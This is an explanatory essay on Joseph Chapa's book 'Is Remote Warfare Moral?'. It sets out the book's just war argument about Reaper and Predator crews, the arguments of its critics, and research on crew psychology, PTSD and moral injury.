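# Joseph Chapa's "Is Remote Warfare Moral?" (2022): Its Argument and Its Critics

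## The author, the aircraft and the plan of the book

*Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, published in July 2022, is a book on the ethics of armed drones by Joseph O. Chapa, a US Air Force officer, former drone pilot and moral philosopher. It covers remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs), which are flown by a human crew who are not aboard, and in particular the American MQ-1 Predator and its successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Chapa asks whether people can act rightly when they kill with such aircraft, thousands of miles from their target and in no physical danger.

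Chapa's answer is a conditional yes. He defines war as the defence of a political community, always tragic and only sometimes justified. According to Kuennen's (2023) review of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* in *Joint Force Quarterly*, Chapa argues that an unjust threat gives certain members of the community a licence to use lethal force against it. That reasoning applies wherever those members are. Each strike must still pass the tests that apply to any other weapon, and Chapa holds that crews flying remotely can be as "discriminate, proportionate, and necessary" in their use of force as crews aboard their aircraft (p. 122, quoted in Christopher Coyne's review for the Independent Institute). He is claiming that remote strikes can meet those tests, not that every strike by the United States has met them.

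Chapa was a pilot before he became a professional philosopher. By 2014 he had served in two operational squadrons and a training unit, run weapons and tactics for a squadron, and become an instructor pilot. Marine Corps University's biography, *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph O. Chapa, USAF*, credits him with more than 1,400 hours as pilot and instructor. He later taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy, then went to Oxford, where he earned his doctorate in 2020. The biography gives his thesis title as "The Limits of Liability in War". (In this literature, a person is liable to attack if attacking him does him no wrong.) He became the Department of the Air Force's first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer, the post he held when *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* appeared, and later joined the faculty of the Marine Command and Staff College. Air University Press's *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, which introduces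 him as the author of a 2026 book on artificial intelligence, lists a more recent post in the Air Force Chief of Staff's Strategic Studies Group and describes him as about to retire.

### How a strike works

Two people crew the aircraft from a ground control station, often in the United States. The pilot flies the aircraft and is in command. The sensor operator works the cameras and the laser and guides the weapon to the target. A Predator carries two Hellfire missiles of about 100 pounds each, and Reaper crews can also drop 500-pound bombs. Some scholars have called these aircraft robotic or semi-autonomous. Chapa considers this a plain mistake, since no part of releasing a weapon is automatic.

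Much of the work is close air support, which the U.S. Air Force describes in *Close Air Support* (2020) as the use of weapons so close to friendly ground troops that air and ground forces have to coordinate in detail to avoid hitting their own side. So these strikes need a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), usually with the ground force, who directs air strikes and clears aircrews to release weapons.

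The controller radios the crew an attack briefing in a standard nine-line format, which includes the target's coordinates. Crew and controller then go through "correlation", in which the controller confirms that the crew have found the correct target. If satisfied, the controller says "cleared hot". Under the strictest form of control, a U.S. Marine Corps training text requires that before saying this, the controller must have seen the target, checked from the geometry of the attack that the weapon will not hit friendly troops, and know that the attacking aircraft has the target or a mark in sight. The pilot decides whether to release the weapon only after receiving this clearance. The crew can sometimes still steer a guided weapon away to a safe spot in the last moments of its flight.

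A controller who says "cleared hot" gives the pilot permission to strike. In *Inside Britain's Reaper Force*, a review of Peter Lee's book of stories from Royal Air Force crews, Chapa (2018) writes that this clearance "does not constitute an order". He compares the arrangement to the two keys in a nuclear silo, since a strike requires both the controller's clearance and the pilot's "consent to release".

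American doctrine fits this reading. *JP 3-09.3*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on close air support, gives the controller authority to direct the movements of attacking aircraft and to "grant weapons release clearance". It also requires every participant, including aircrew, to make every effort to identify friendly troops, enemies and civilians before a weapon leaves the aircraft. But the manual makes the ground commander the "supported" commander, who sets the priority, effects and timing of air attacks. A pilot therefore has the authority to decline a clearance, but in doing so he refuses the people he is there to help.

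Lee's book describes such a case. A British crew watched an armed man come out of a compound as friendly troops approached. The Taliban had been attacking those troops from the area for days. The crew had every approval they needed to fire, but the details looked wrong to them, and they judged the man to be a farmer in the wrong place. The controller told the pilot over the radio that "brothers are going to die because of you", but the pilot still did not fire.

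The controller can also withhold the clearance a crew needs to fire. Another British crew repeatedly saw an enemy sniper team fire through a hole in a wall and slip back into a building. Each time the team disappeared, the crew lost the positive identification that their rules required. The crew all but begged for clearance, but the ground commander kept to the rules, and by the end a British soldier had been shot.

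Much of Chapa's later argument depends on this point of procedure. If clearance were an order, the moral judgment in a strike would belong mainly to the controller and the commander behind him, and there would be less to say about the courage or wisdom of a pilot in Nevada. Some readers still treat clearance as an order. Kirkus Reviews, for example, describes the stories in *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* as being about pilots who "disobey orders", but on Chapa's account a pilot who refuses a clearance has not disobeyed anyone. However, the manual's rules on controllers and supported commanders apply to close air support, which by definition involves friendly troops near the target. They do not settle how free a crew would be to refuse a different kind of mission, such as an attack on a single car in a country where no American soldiers are present.

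### The tests for an act in war

Chapa works within just war theory, the tradition concerned with when going to war is justified (*jus ad bellum*) and how war may be fought (*jus in bello*). Coyne places the book's analysis in the second branch, which sets three tests for any act of force. Discrimination means aiming only at legitimate targets. Proportionality forbids harm that is excessive relative to the good sought. Necessity forbids using more force than the purpose requires.

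Suppose a Reaper crew see a man setting up what looks like a mortar in an empty field within range of a friendly patrol. A strike on him passes the test of discrimination if he is an enemy fighter about to shell the patrol, but not if he is a farmer with a length of irrigation pipe. If the fighter were instead on the roof of a crowded apartment block, he would still be a legitimate target, but destroying the building to stop a few shells would kill far more people than it saved, so the strike would be disproportionate. Even in the empty field, killing him fails the test of necessity if the patrol could take him prisoner at no real risk. Using a 500-pound bomb where a small missile would do also fails that test.

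Nothing in the example changes if the pilot is overhead in a cockpit, so Chapa treats the aircraft as one more weapon under old rules. He applies those rules to the most disputed missions too. According to Cronshaw's (2024) review of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, Chapa holds that operations against "high-value" individuals are justified only when they pass all three tests, and that they must be necessary to stop an unjust threat and protect innocent people elsewhere.

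### The seven chapters

Political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart goes through the book chapter by chapter in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*.

1. A history of the Predator, the Reaper and remote warfare more generally.
2. "Riskless warfare", in which one side's combatants can kill without physical danger to themselves, and whether people who fight that way can be warriors at all.
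3. The psychology of the crews. Chapa rejects both the idea that they kill as if playing a video game and the idea that post-traumatic stress is ravaging them.
4. Whom a crew may justifiably kill. Chapa asks first whether the target is a threat, and then whether force is proportionate and necessary to stop it.
5. Human judgment, including the controller's role, the crews' disagreements with controllers, and what Chapa calls the judgment gap, the distance between the point where someone applies judgment and the effects of that judgment.
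6. Virtue, and the charge that remote killing is cowardly. The martial virtues, traditionally courage, loyalty and honour, are the traits a good combatant needs, and Chapa asks how a crew in no danger could acquire them.
7. The future: the spread of these aircraft to other countries, and artificial intelligence in war.

Throughout, the book distinguishes strategic questions, which concern national policy, from tactical ones, which concern what individual crew members do. The strategic questions include whether cheap and safe strikes tempt presidents into wars they should avoid, and the use of force in countries where the United States is not openly fighting. An example of a tactical question is whether a pilot should release a particular missile.

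Chapa does discuss policy. He warns that remote weapons "threaten to make warfare commonplace", and the book includes an analysis of the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. But Cronshaw finds that it puts more emphasis on the operators and how they apply their judgment. This emphasis makes some sense, since Chapa observes in *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, a 2021 chapter for E-International Relations, that much of the existing literature had concentrated on policy and that the crews' own judgment was understudied. It also has a drawback, because a crew can behave impeccably in a campaign that should never have begun.

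### Why he wrote as an operator

Chapa had complained for years that people who wrote about drones did not know how crews worked. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and War in the Public Relations Domain*, Chapa (2014) criticizes an account of a drone strike in *The Atlantic* by Mark Bowden, who wrote *Black Hawk Down*. Bowden's protagonist is a 19-year-old "soldier" and "young pilot" who fires a missile on his first mission at the controls. Chapa points out that Air Force crews are airmen, that a 19-year-old in an enlisted rank cannot be an Air Force pilot, and that nobody handles the controls for the first time in combat. He reasoned that if so careful a writer could get this wrong, reliable information was too scarce. He called this "the epistemic problem" and blamed it partly on official secrecy.

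He sharpened the complaint in 2017 in *"Drone Ethics" and the Civil-Military Gap*, published in War on the Rocks. He wrote that so few crew members had told their stories that the references in the literature had become circular, with scholars citing one another in chains that led to a single interview or memoir, or back to the scholar who started the chain.

His main example is the software Bugsplat. Medea Benjamin, founder of the antiwar group Code Pink, wrote in her 2013 book *Drone Warfare* that the program showed the dead as blobs resembling squashed insects, and that its name had become slang for people killed by drones. Chapa replies that the program did not depict people but predicted how the blast and fragments of a given weapon would spread around a given target. For a bomb dropped on a house, the pattern has a long ray through the open door, shorter ones through the windows and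 very little through the concrete walls, so the picture looks like an insect on a windscreen. The software was meant to reduce civilian casualties, and it had been called FAST-CD since 2003. Benjamin's version still spread, reaching a group of artists in Pakistan who laid out a huge portrait of a child for drone crews to see and called the campaign "#notabugsplat".

The chain of citation is clearer in a related case. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wrote in his book *Drone* that crews call people who run from a strike "squirters" because they supposedly urinate in terror. He cited a post on the *London Review of Books* blog that gave no source. Chapa says that the word is a standard military radio term for anyone or anything leaving the target area on the ground, and that it comes from how this looks on an infrared camera, like water from a pinprick in a balloon.

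These corrections are useful, but they concern only terminology. Chapa grants that someone might still ask what the name Bugsplat reveals about the people who chose it, and objects only to starting that discussion from a false etymology. Only the crews can report how they regard the people they watch and kill, and he ended the essay by urging them to talk more. He later interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff.

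One obvious worry is that Chapa is defending his own profession. He was a serving officer when he wrote *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, the people he vindicates are his former colleagues, and at least one reviewer, at Publishers Weekly, found the book "somewhat self-serving". His 2014 article adds to this worry, since in it he urged the government to run an international public relations campaign for these aircraft, led by the Air Force, though he specified that it should publicise true information. His position matters a great deal when he reports what crews feel or how often they refuse a shot, because outsiders have few means of checking him. His argument that a person may kill justly without risking his own life doesn't depend on trusting him, since readers can test it step by step.

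## Whether a pilot in no physical danger can fight justly and honourably

People who object to the safety of drone crews usually combine a complaint about justice with one about honour. They say that someone who cannot be hurt has no right to kill enemy soldiers, and that even if he has the right, what he does is not soldiering. According to Kirkus Reviews, Chapa starts from the common belief that war involves the "courage of, risk to, and potential sacrifice by combatants", which makes a man who kills from thousands of miles away look more like an assassin than a warrior. The two complaints need separate answers, because a hangman may act lawfully without being thought brave, and a brave man can fight for an unjust cause.

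### Kahn's argument from shared risk

The best-known version of the complaint about justice is the legal scholar Paul Kahn's. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he argues that American military policy increasingly aims at warfare without risk to American forces, and that this strains the traditional moral justification of combat. He concludes that without "the reciprocal imposition of risk" warfare must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. He does not conclude that all killing without such risk is murder. Under policing rules, an officer may not shoot a man just for wearing an enemy uniform, and generally has to arrest him if possible.

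In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Sebastian Kaempf asks why soldiers may kill one another without committing murder, when killing is normally murder. The reason cannot be that enemy soldiers deserve to die. Most have no personal quarrel with the people they fight, and just war theorists have traditionally not blamed them for their leaders' decision to go to war. The philosopher Michael Walzer calls this the "moral equality of soldiers". Kaempf therefore bases the permission to kill on mutual danger, which allows each soldier to kill the other in self-defence. This would also explain why soldiers may not kill prisoners or civilians, who threaten nobody. If one side is out of danger, its soldiers can no longer appeal to self-defence.

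Kaempf accepts that armies have always tried to strike without being struck, and that a successful ambush is not murder. He asks only for rough symmetry of risk over the whole war, rather than in each attack. He thinks the United States has stopped meeting even that loose standard since Vietnam. No American died in combat in the 1999 air war over Kosovo. In the first six months of the war in Afghanistan, 40 American soldiers died, only eight of them in combat.

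### The complaint about honour

Colonel M. Shane Riza of the US Air Force is more concerned with what safety does to the people who fight. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, he describes a technological way of war that is moving towards total immunity for combatants. He holds that people can find no real meaning in war unless they have a sense of the tragic and face a personal test of will and skill, often at great risk. He pleads for preserving a warrior spirit, or at least a warrior class, but leaves open whether killing by long-distance video dulls or intensifies the experience of killing.

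In *War without virtue?* (2013), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the complaint more precise. He gives practical reasons why armies need courage, loyalty and honour. Every rule needs interpreting, and soldiers in battle rarely have time to work through a complicated set of rules, so armies depend on good habits. Loyalty leads soldiers to accept danger for their unit, and a sense of honour helps them resist the temptation to loot or rape. Habits come from practice, and Sparrow argues that "desk jockey warriors" who kill from an air-conditioned room don't need courage and have no chance to develop it.

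Sparrow later conceded part of this in *Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015), a reply to Jesse Kirkpatrick, who had defended the courage of drone crews. Sparrow grants that a crew member who refuses an immoral order can show moral courage, the willingness to do right at a cost to one's career or standing. He doubts that this is *martial* courage, because military lawyers and accountants may also have to defy improper orders, and nobody thinks of them as warriors. Besides, if crews show their courage best by refusing to kill, conscientious objectors would seem to have the most courage. He allows that crews who kill in full awareness of how serious killing is might show a distinctively martial moral courage, but he thinks the evidence on how many crews are like this is mixed.

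Many people, both military and civilian, share the feeling behind these arguments. Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, planned to give drone operators a Distinguished Warfare Medal that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2013 after an uproar. More recently, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Innocence and Impotence* describes a conversation about whether drone operators in Ukraine could be called aces. The author's colleagues decided that the title "felt cheap" because the operators were too safe.

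Sparrow does not conclude from this that drones are unethical. He sees "a very large gap" between the two claims and points out that civilians living under them may prefer careful technicians to warriors with less accurate weapons.

### Defence instead of a duel

Both complaints rest on a picture of war as a "duel" between enemies who risk their lives on a battlefield, which Chapa finds misleading, according to Publishers Weekly. A duel is a contest, so a duellist who secretly wears armour cheats. But Chapa defines war as a defence, and a defence does not have to be fair to the attacker. For example, a bodyguard who shoots an assassin from behind bulletproof glass does not wrong the assassin.

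The permission to kill therefore comes from what the target is doing to people he has no right to harm, and the person who stops him need not be among those in danger. A crew still has to answer the questions in the book's fourth chapter, first about the threat and then about the force needed to stop it.

Chapa describes a real example in his 2019 review of the essay collection *Military Virtues*. In 2015, a Reaper crew was supporting a ground force as it cleared a village in the Middle East. A firefight broke out, and the friendly troops formed two groups to close in on the enemy between them. The controller asked the crew to attack fighters at a particular location.

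If those fighters had been enemies shooting at the friendly troops, they would have been a threat, and an unjust one if the troops were fighting in a just cause. A strike would still have been wrong if the troops could have stopped the fighters just as safely without it, or if it was likely to kill several families in the neighbouring houses for a small military gain. The pilot's safety does not affect these judgements. If he had been flying low enough for the fighters to shoot at him, he would have been braver, but the families would have been no safer and the fighters no more liable to attack.

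The crew never got beyond the question of whether the fighters were a threat. Their tactics, clothes and weapons did not look like the enemy's, so the pilot refused to fire. Eight to ten minutes later, the controller realised that the fighters were his own men.

None of the three tests depends on where the pilot sits, so it follows easily, as Chapa concludes, that remote operations can pass them as well as traditionally piloted ones can. Only evidence from actual campaigns could show how often crews pass them.

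### Is remote warfare riskless?

Chapa also denies that remote warfare is riskless. He has written about these objections for years. Air University Press lists work on the subject from a 2013 article in Spanish to a 2018 chapter called "The Ethics of Remote Weapons: Reapers, Red Herrings, and a Real Problem". In an early essay for CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, he responds to Kahn by name. He begins with a weak argument, that calling remote war riskless assumes at least one side employs no people. Kahn does not need this assumption, because he is worried about people who kill in safety. Chapa then gives three better replies.

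He points out that nobody has yet fought a war with drones alone, and that the troops a drone crew supports are in mortal danger. This is an especially good answer to Kaempf, who measures risk over the whole war. Kaempf counts 1,961 American military deaths in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq by August 2012, which he considers low for such long wars. Still, when a Taliban fighter shot at an American patrol, each side was in danger from the other, and a Reaper crew protecting the patrol had joined that fight.

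The reply does not work where there is no patrol. In a note, Chapa tries to extend it to Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. He reasons that because the United States legally classed its targets there as imminent threats, even those strikes were self-defence and therefore involved risk. This argument depends heavily on a legal classification. The people at risk would also mostly be civilians at home, whereas Kahn is writing about mutual danger between combatants.

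Chapa also replies that a government that fights from home turns its home bases into military targets. He compares an F-15E pilot asleep on a base in Afghanistan with a drone operator asleep in her own house. An attack on the pilot would probably kill other service members as well, while an attack on the drone operator might kill her husband and children. An enemy state could be legally entitled to attack her there if she were militarily important enough, but Al Qaeda could not, because any violence by a terrorist network is illegal. Sparrow agrees that a well-armed enemy would probably aim cruise missiles at these bases, but observes that the janitors would then need courage too. He thinks that in the wars the United States had actually been fighting, crews on heavily guarded bases were arguably safer than ordinary Americans.

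Chapa's remaining reply is that crews run a psychological risk. They kill for reasons other than self-defence, and he thinks it plausible that this does lasting harm. He also expected the risk to grow. Crews are already about as far from their targets as the size of the Earth allows, so new technology cannot add much distance, but it can improve the picture until pilots see faces where they now see figures. However, psychological risk cannot restore the symmetry that Kahn wants, because the enemy does not impose that risk.

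### Enemy soldiers who are not to blame

Chapa's case against Kahn has to rest on the defence of others. The difficulty is an enemy soldier who is dangerous but not to blame, such as a nineteen-year-old conscript whose government has lied to him about the war. On Kahn's account, an opposing soldier may kill the conscript because they threaten each other. If the opposing soldier is a pilot in Nevada, whom the conscript cannot threaten, Kahn can ask what the conscript has done to make himself liable to be killed by that pilot.

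Traditional just war theory favours Chapa. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* explains that "innocent" means currently harmless, and that combatants lose their immunity because they pose a threat to others. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review essay on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work, attributes a similar view to Walzer, that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Neither account requires a conscript to threaten the particular person who kills him. If he is shooting at a patrol, the pilot overhead has the same grounds for shooting him as the riflemen in the patrol do.

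Kaempf offers Kosovo as the extreme case of riskless war. NATO pilots were in little danger there, but the Serbian forces they attacked were driving Kosovo Albanians from their homes and killing them. If there was a right to attack those forces, it is hard to believe that it depended on the danger to the pilots.

But if NATO had used only remotely piloted aircraft, a conscript at an air defence battery near Belgrade could have hit nothing but empty aircraft. To justify killing him, Chapa would have to say that the conscript was protecting the forces who were attacking civilians. That is reasonable, but it justifies killing him for contributing to a threat that others pose rather than for posing one himself, and munitions workers and taxpayers contribute too. Kahn's account avoids this problem, but it forbids the strike unless the rules of policing would allow it.

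If the licence to kill comes from answering an *unjust* threat, as Chapa's definition has it, soldiers on the unjust side seem to have no licence, no matter how carefully they choose their targets. Kaempf, by contrast, holds that soldiers on both sides of a war may fight. On Chapa's definition, a pilot has to care whether his country should be at war, a question that Walzer leaves to political leaders.

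Defence of others is weakest as a justification when a crew follow one man's car in a country where no American troops are fighting. He isn't shooting at anyone. The threat he poses lies in the future, and the crew know of it mainly through intelligence they cannot check. On Chapa's terms, the strike could still be justified if it were needed to protect innocent people elsewhere. But the crew cannot see those people on their screens as they can see a patrol under fire, and Kahn's demand for something like police rules is most persuasive in such cases.

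### Killing as sacrifice

Chapa based a separate argument on the psychological risk in a 2017 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He argues that when a pilot kills remotely in defence of another person, the killing can be an act of sacrifice, because it exposes the pilot to psychological risk and he is motivated to a significant degree by something other than self-interest.

Suppose a machine gun has pinned down a squad. A rifleman in the squad who kills the gunner saves himself as well as his friends, while a Reaper pilot who kills the gunner saves only the squad. The pilot's safety, which critics hold against him, therefore removes the most obvious selfish reason for shooting.

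The premise about risk has reasonable support. Sparrow cites two studies in which some drone operators had mental health problems, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress, at rates comparable to those of pilots of manned aircraft. Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, also counts psychological harm among the significant challenges of the work. But Chapa denies in the book that post-traumatic stress is ravaging the crews, which makes the premise harder to use, because the better the crews are coping, the smaller their sacrifice. Chapa could answer that moral injury is a different harm from post-traumatic stress, and that a risk is still a risk even if no harm results, as when a soldier comes back unhurt from a rescue under fire.

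The premise about motive is true of some pilots but probably not all, since people also fire for their careers or their colleagues' approval. Sparrow mentions press reports of crews who were eager to attack and excited when they did, as well as accounts of crews who agonised over it. Chapa requires only a significant degree of unselfish motive, so mixed motives do not refute his argument, but outsiders have no good way to measure them.

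Even if both premises are true, they do not make the killing just, because a pilot serving an aggressor could also risk his peace of mind and act entirely for his comrades. The argument is a better answer to the charge of dishonour, since peace of mind is something a physically safe pilot can give up for others.

### Which virtues a remote crew needs

Chapa had already answered Riza in a 2016 article with Dave Blair. Blair had flown AC-130 gunships on three tours in Iraq before he moved to the Predator, according to a Lawfare article by Blair and House, so he knew both crewed and remote flying. Chapa and Blair criticise Riza's method and say that he misunderstands how these aircraft relate to military history and to risk. They then draw on some of the early just war thinkers to propose an ethos of humility, charity and war as a last resort. This is quite far from Riza's concern with meaning,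 because someone who regards war as a last resort has little reason to want it as a test of himself.

In the book, Chapa gives a fuller account of virtue, in which the traits a good combatant needs depend on what the defence of the community requires, and so can change with the work. Kuennen illustrates this with a Union infantryman at Gettysburg, who had to stand and fire while men beside him were being shot, and an MQ-9 sensor operator, who has to guide a missile accurately onto a person she may have been watching for some time.

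According to Cronshaw, Chapa asks remote crews for moral courage, loyalty to the best interests of the people they support, and respect for the dignity of those in the target area. They also need extra practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires. The crew in the village case needed several of these at once. They served the ground force by refusing its controller's request, and it took judgment to see that refusing was loyal. Sparrow thinks loyalty requires less of drone crews than of marines in the field. He sees this as partly an advantage, because it makes the crews better able to resist peer pressure to act immorally.

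Respect for dignity is the hardest of these traits to derive from the defence of the community. Kuennen summarises the martial virtues as "whatever qualities of character empower Servicemembers to effectively combat unjust threats". By that standard, indifference to the people on the screen might count as a virtue if it helped crews shoot well. Chapa clearly does not want this result. In his review of *Military Virtues* he objects to treating obedience and discipline as true virtues, because members of the SS had them too. He follows Aristotle in holding that a virtue makes someone flourish as a human being and not only as a soldier.

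Chapa's example in *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* is Achilles, who had ample physical courage and whom we judge for defiling Hector's body, not for killing him. In the book he applies the same standard to modern crews, writing that Predator pilot and Greek soldier alike "must cultivate the ability to take life without giving up humanity" (p. 83, quoted by Cronshaw). This ideal is attractive, but it comes from a view about what is good for human beings, and the needs of defence alone would not produce it.

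Chapa still gives physical courage some role. In the same passage, he asks both the pilot and the Greek soldier to be willing to lose their limbs or lives if required. Pilots in Nevada have not yet been required to do so. Many infantrymen also serve for years without seeing combat, and we usually still call them soldiers. But infantrymen train for danger and expect it, and Sparrow argues that people keep a virtue only by exercising it. He warns that if a well-armed enemy fired missiles at the bases, crews who had never needed physical courage might lack it.

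## What distance does to crews' feelings and judgment

In his third chapter, Chapa rejects two popular claims, that drone crews kill as if playing a video game and that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is ravaging them. These claims come from rather different kinds of writing.

Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, finds the video-game account in several academic and official sources. On this account, a screen reduces people to shapes, which makes them too easy to kill. Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned in 2010 of a "playstation mentality to killing". The ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote of "cubicle warriors" who might be so little affected by killing that they would do things they would never do in person.

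The trauma account is more common in journalism. Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* is typical, although its figures contradict its headline. It reports that 4.3 percent of drone operators had moderate to severe PTSD, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment. Military.com's *The War You Never Leave* (2025) gives the same figures but dwells on crews who must keep watching after a strike as people gather bodies into blankets.

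In Chapa's view the crews, with some exceptions, "are emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD" (p. 108, quoted in The Strategy Bridge).

### What crews feel when they kill

The best evidence of engagement comes from Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown the F-16, the Predator and the Reaper. For his dissertation, he interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed remotely. Campo reports in *Distance in War* (2015) that nearly three-quarters had an emotional response to their first kill, and that about a third felt negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had mixed feelings about a single strike, usually satisfaction at protecting friendly troops and regret at taking a life. Four percent disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, and half of them hid this from their superiors. One crew member could not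 talk to his wife on the night after his first kill. Days later he began thinking about a child who would grow up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help.

Every person Campo interviewed denied that the work was like a video game, but this is weak evidence because hardly anyone would accept such an insulting comparison. His finding that 94 percent had some psychological response to their first kill is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes pride and excitement, which gamers feel too. The regret and avoidance he found are much harder to explain if crews think of their targets as shapes on a screen. Campo had no comparison group, though, and accepts that he cannot say whether drone crews are more or less engaged than crews who fly aboard their aircraft.

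Blair and House (2017), in *Avengers in Wrath*, say crews feel close to people 7,000 miles away because crews can see them clearly and watch them for a long time. A sensor operator may have to guess that a man will sprint when he hears the missile, and to guess well she has to imagine being him. Blair and House also recount a case that Chapa described to show how painful this closeness can be. A pilot, himself a parent, waited hours for a man who helped run a terrorist network to walk far enough from his child for a safe shot. The missile killed only the man. The child then walked back and began to arrange the pieces of his father into a human shape, and the pilot asked for another crew to take over.

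This explanation does not fit all of Campo's results. He found that crews with high-definition video responded no differently from crews without it, and that tracking a target for a long time made no appreciable difference either. These results also count against Chapa's earlier prediction that sharper pictures would increase the psychological risk. A finding by Blair and House may explain Campo's results. When a target had done terrible things, such as keeping slaves or beheading prisoners, crews who knew more about him found the strike easier to bear. If long observation makes some strikes harder and others easier, the average response might not change. Campo found the strongest responses when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike harmed or nearly harmed people or property other than the target.

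### How common is PTSD?

Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, has led several surveys of the crews. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues invited Predator and Reaper operators across the United States to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire. About half responded, and these 1,084 people rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven met the symptom criteria for PTSD, which is the source of the 4.3 percent figure in the press.

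The true rate could be higher. Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that some operators may have doubted that the survey was anonymous and played down their symptoms. They also cannot tell how the half who didn't respond would have answered, and a questionnaire is less reliable than a clinical interview. But some of the distress may have come from earlier combat deployments, which a quarter of the respondents had been on, rather than from drone work.

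Chappelle's group later surveyed 715 people who had been exposed to at least one traumatic event through remote warfare. In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), they report that 6.15 percent met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The survey covered only people with such exposure and used a newer checklist, so this figure does not show that PTSD had become more common.

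Much of the crews' strain seems to come from ordinary working conditions. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, found high distress in about 11 percent of operators but high levels of PTSD symptoms in fewer than 2 percent. The operators mainly blamed shift work and staff shortages. In the survey of 1,084 operators, those who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely as the others to meet the PTSD criteria.

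Researchers disagree about whether drone crews have worse mental health than other aircrew. Enemark and Sparrow both cite evidence that the two groups have similar rates of problems; Enemark's comes from a study of military health records from 2003 to 2011. But Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) quotes a 2023 literature review that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to compare the two groups, with a report due in December 2026. As far as surveys can measure, Chapa is right that PTSD has not ravaged drone crews, but it is less clear that they are doing as well as other aircrew.

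### Moral injury

A person without PTSD can still suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's deep beliefs about how people should be treated. Asked whether he had PTSD, Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator whom Enemark quotes, answered that "my deal is more moral injury". He said in another interview that he had no fear, but that taking a life had been "soul-crushing".

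The PTSD surveys could easily miss someone like Bryant. The 17 questions in the 2014 survey cover symptoms such as nightmares, trouble sleeping, irritability and feeling cut off from others, but not whether the respondent thinks he did wrong. We can therefore infer little from low rates of PTSD about moral injury, which, according to Cronshaw, Chapa treats as a real possibility for crews.

Research on moral injury in drone personnel is only beginning. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, note that most earlier work concerned troops in the field. They surveyed roughly 370 drone personnel on 16 kinds of combat event seen remotely, and compared the answers with scores on a moral injury scale. Harm to non-combatants and a sense of responsibility for what happened had the strongest links to moral injury. This agrees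 with the 2019 survey, in which people who felt they shared responsibility for harm to bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD.

But the scale asks people about their exposure to things they consider wrong, so those who had watched civilians die would be expected to score higher. The study was also designed to identify which events are associated with moral injury, not how many crew members have it. Colon Rivera and colleagues add that the people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave the service. If so, surveys and interviews of serving crews would tend to understate the work's harm.

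### The judgment gap

In his 2021 chapter for E-International Relations, Chapa distinguishes how a strike affects the crew from what the crew can do about it. He introduces the term "phronetic distance", from *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to mean the distance between the battlefield and the point where someone applies human judgment. In the book he calls a closely related idea the judgment gap (p. 140).

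An archer at Agincourt had a small gap of this kind. He could not steer an arrow after releasing it, but it landed within seconds, so the knight he had aimed at was probably still there. Over most of military history, longer-range weapons have widened the gap. Chapa illustrates this with two American attempts to kill Osama bin Laden.

In 1998, US Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at a site near Khost in Afghanistan, where American officials believed bin Laden was. He had planned to go there, but on the road he asked his companions whether they would prefer Khost or Kabul, and they chose Kabul. The officer who launched the missiles could not have known this, and could not have called the missiles back even if he had found out.

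Chapa puts the ship about 500 miles from the target and gives the missiles a flight time of four to six hours. These figures cannot both be right, because they imply a speed of about 83 to 125 miles an hour. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 550 miles an hour, so it would cover the distance in about an hour. Four to six hours might be reasonable for the whole delay between an order and the impact, but Chapa gives it as time in the air. The mistake does not damage his argument, because an hour is still long enough for a man to go somewhere else.

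In 2011, by contrast, the Americans who killed bin Laden in Abbottabad were at the scene. The solid walls around his compound disturbed the air as the chain-link fence at their practice site had not, and the first helicopter had to make a forced landing inside. The second pilot, unsure whether the enemy had shot it down, changed the plan and landed outside. Officials in Washington lost contact with the team for 20 to 25 minutes, so the team had to decide what to do. Chapa also argues that the team decided during the raid to kill bin Laden rather than capture him. This example is weaker because, as Chapa concedes in a note, one special operations officer said that nobody had ever intended to take bin Laden prisoner.

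A Reaper crew is much farther from the target than the naval officer was, but it has more in common with the raiders. The crew members watch the target until the missile hits, they can talk to the troops nearby, and the pilot can refuse to fire at the last moment. In his review of the book, Kuennen describes this as a small judgment gap despite the large physical distance.

### When crews refuse to fire

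To judge whether crews use this position well, Chapa relies mainly on what crew members told him and Campo. He conducted his 31 interviews with Reaper personnel at two Air Force bases in March 2019. He recorded just over eight hours of audio, about 15 minutes per person, and says he wanted first-hand perspectives rather than quantitative findings.

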